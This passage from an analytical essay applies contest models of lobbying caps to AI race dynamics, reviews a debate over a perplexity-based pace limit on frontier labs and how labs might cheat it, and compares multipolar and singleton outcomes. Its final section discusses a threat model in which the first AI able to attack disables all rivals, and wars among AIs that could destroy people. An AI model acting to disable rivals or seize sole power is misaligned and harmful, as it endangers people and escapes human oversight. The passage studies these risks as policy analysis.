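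With the cap, the side that values the prize less also wins more often, half the time instead of a quarter, which raises the average misallocation loss from 12.5 to 25. Together, the two sides lose 73 out of 100, compared with 50 without a cap. In this example, only a cap below 12.5 reduces the combined loss.

The result is less worrying where luck matters more. In Tullock's contest with m = 1 and the same two values, total spending is about 33 without a cap. A cap of 15 on each side makes the weaker side spend slightly more, but the total falls to about 27. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* also finds that a lower cap always reduces the spending expected before anyone knows how much the rivals value the prize. *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2005) shows that the paradox in Che and Gale's model disappears if rivals can exceed the cap at a higher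 cost.

In AI, a limit could bring a lab that had almost given up back into the race, because the leader could no longer pull away. The danger would be greater if the follower were less careful. A strict limit well below what both labs could reach would be safer than one that held back only the leader.

### Whether labs could get around a limit

OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as writing code. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure earlier in November and published the company's scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki saying this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

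Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's scores too and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its o3 model, although GPT-4.5 was weaker. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3.

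Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push labs toward reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce AIs with unintended goals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wants at least as much attention given to how much AI contributes to building new models and how well people can monitor it. Kaplan proposes tracking both, along with the overall ability of finished models.

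The available estimate suggests a perplexity limit would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with public weights. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best public models overall. If leading labs followed the same pattern, a limit would at most halve their progress. Ivanov isn't sure they would, especially once reinforcement learning became the main way to improve.

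A limit that slowed progress wouldn't necessarily reduce spending. If it doubled the cost of each unit of progress, two equal labs in Tullock's contest with m = 1 would spend the same total as before but make half as much progress. The benefit would be more time for safety research.

Labs could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but subtler ones might work.

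Larsen and colleagues also worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If research continued at its old pace, two years under a limit that halved progress would leave about a year's worth of unused improvements. A lab that broke the agreement could use them very quickly, so the temptation to cheat would grow. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit because it would provide more time and create a standard that labs could improve. They would like it more if it also restricted research into better training methods.

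### A multipolar world or a singleton

If these measures failed, would a singleton be better? Suppose N equal parties can either share the value left after rivalry destroys a fraction D of it, or hold a lottery that destroys no value and gives one of them everything. Sharing gives each party (1 − D)/N of the total, while the lottery gives each a 1/N chance of the whole.

If value is proportional to resources, any loss makes the lottery better. Two parties that lost 4% of 100 units would get 48 each, while the lottery would give each an average of 50.

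If value rises with the square root of resources, sharing is better when

√[(1 − D)/N] > 1/N, which means D < 1 − 1/N

The limit is 50% for two parties, 67% for three and 90% for ten. Equal rivals lose the same shares in Tullock's contest with m = 1. For such parties, a multipolar world is therefore better than the lottery if rivalry wastes any less than this. In the earlier armed peace with γ = 0.8, two rivals lose 40%, so both would prefer sharing to the lottery.

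Real powers are unlikely to find a lottery that wastes none of the prize. Suppose two evenly matched rivals are competing for 100 units of resources, and can create a singleton only through a war that loses 60% of them, including the resources used for arms. Each rival then expects 20 units from the war and 30 from an armed peace that loses 40%. Even powers that value resources in proportion to their quantity should prefer the armed peace. They should want a singleton only if creating it would waste less than the rivalry would.

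The calculation also assumes that the winner's gains are as good for everyone as the winner thinks they are. Forethought warns that a single autocrat could impose narrow values on everyone and leave them nowhere to escape to. Even two systems would let people compare them, and the two could trade so that each got more of what it valued.

Rival powers can also become tyrannies. If each power has a 30% chance of becoming one, on average 30% of the world ends up under tyranny, whether there is one power or several of equal size. But the chance that the whole world ends up under tyranny is 30% with a singleton and only 9% with two powers whose chances are independent. The second power is worth still more if people can move from one to the other.

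Most people would be bystanders in a conflict between AI powers, and their interests could differ from those of the rivals. Suppose people do well under a singleton only if it shares their values, which has probability a. With many AIs, they do well unless a war among the AIs destroys them, which has probability h. They should then prefer many AIs if

h < 1 − a

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, a is 10%, so many AIs would be safer than one if the risk from war was below 90%. If alignment research raised a to 80%, the risk from war would have to be below 20% for many AIs to be safer. This argument for a multipolar world therefore gets weaker as people get better at aligning AI.

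The comparison assumes that some of the many AIs would be friendly and strong enough to protect people. That might not happen if developers trained them all in similar ways, because they could all have the same flaw. Having more AIs would then not give people more allies.

People might not get to choose between the two outcomes. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first AI able to attack disables all its rivals if

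time to attack < rival's lag + time to defend

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, a rival 15 days behind is ready in time and the world stays multipolar. If the rival is 60 days behind, the first AI wins. Helping lagging rivals catch up would therefore make a singleton less likely, but it would also create the evenly matched rivals that waste the most in contests.
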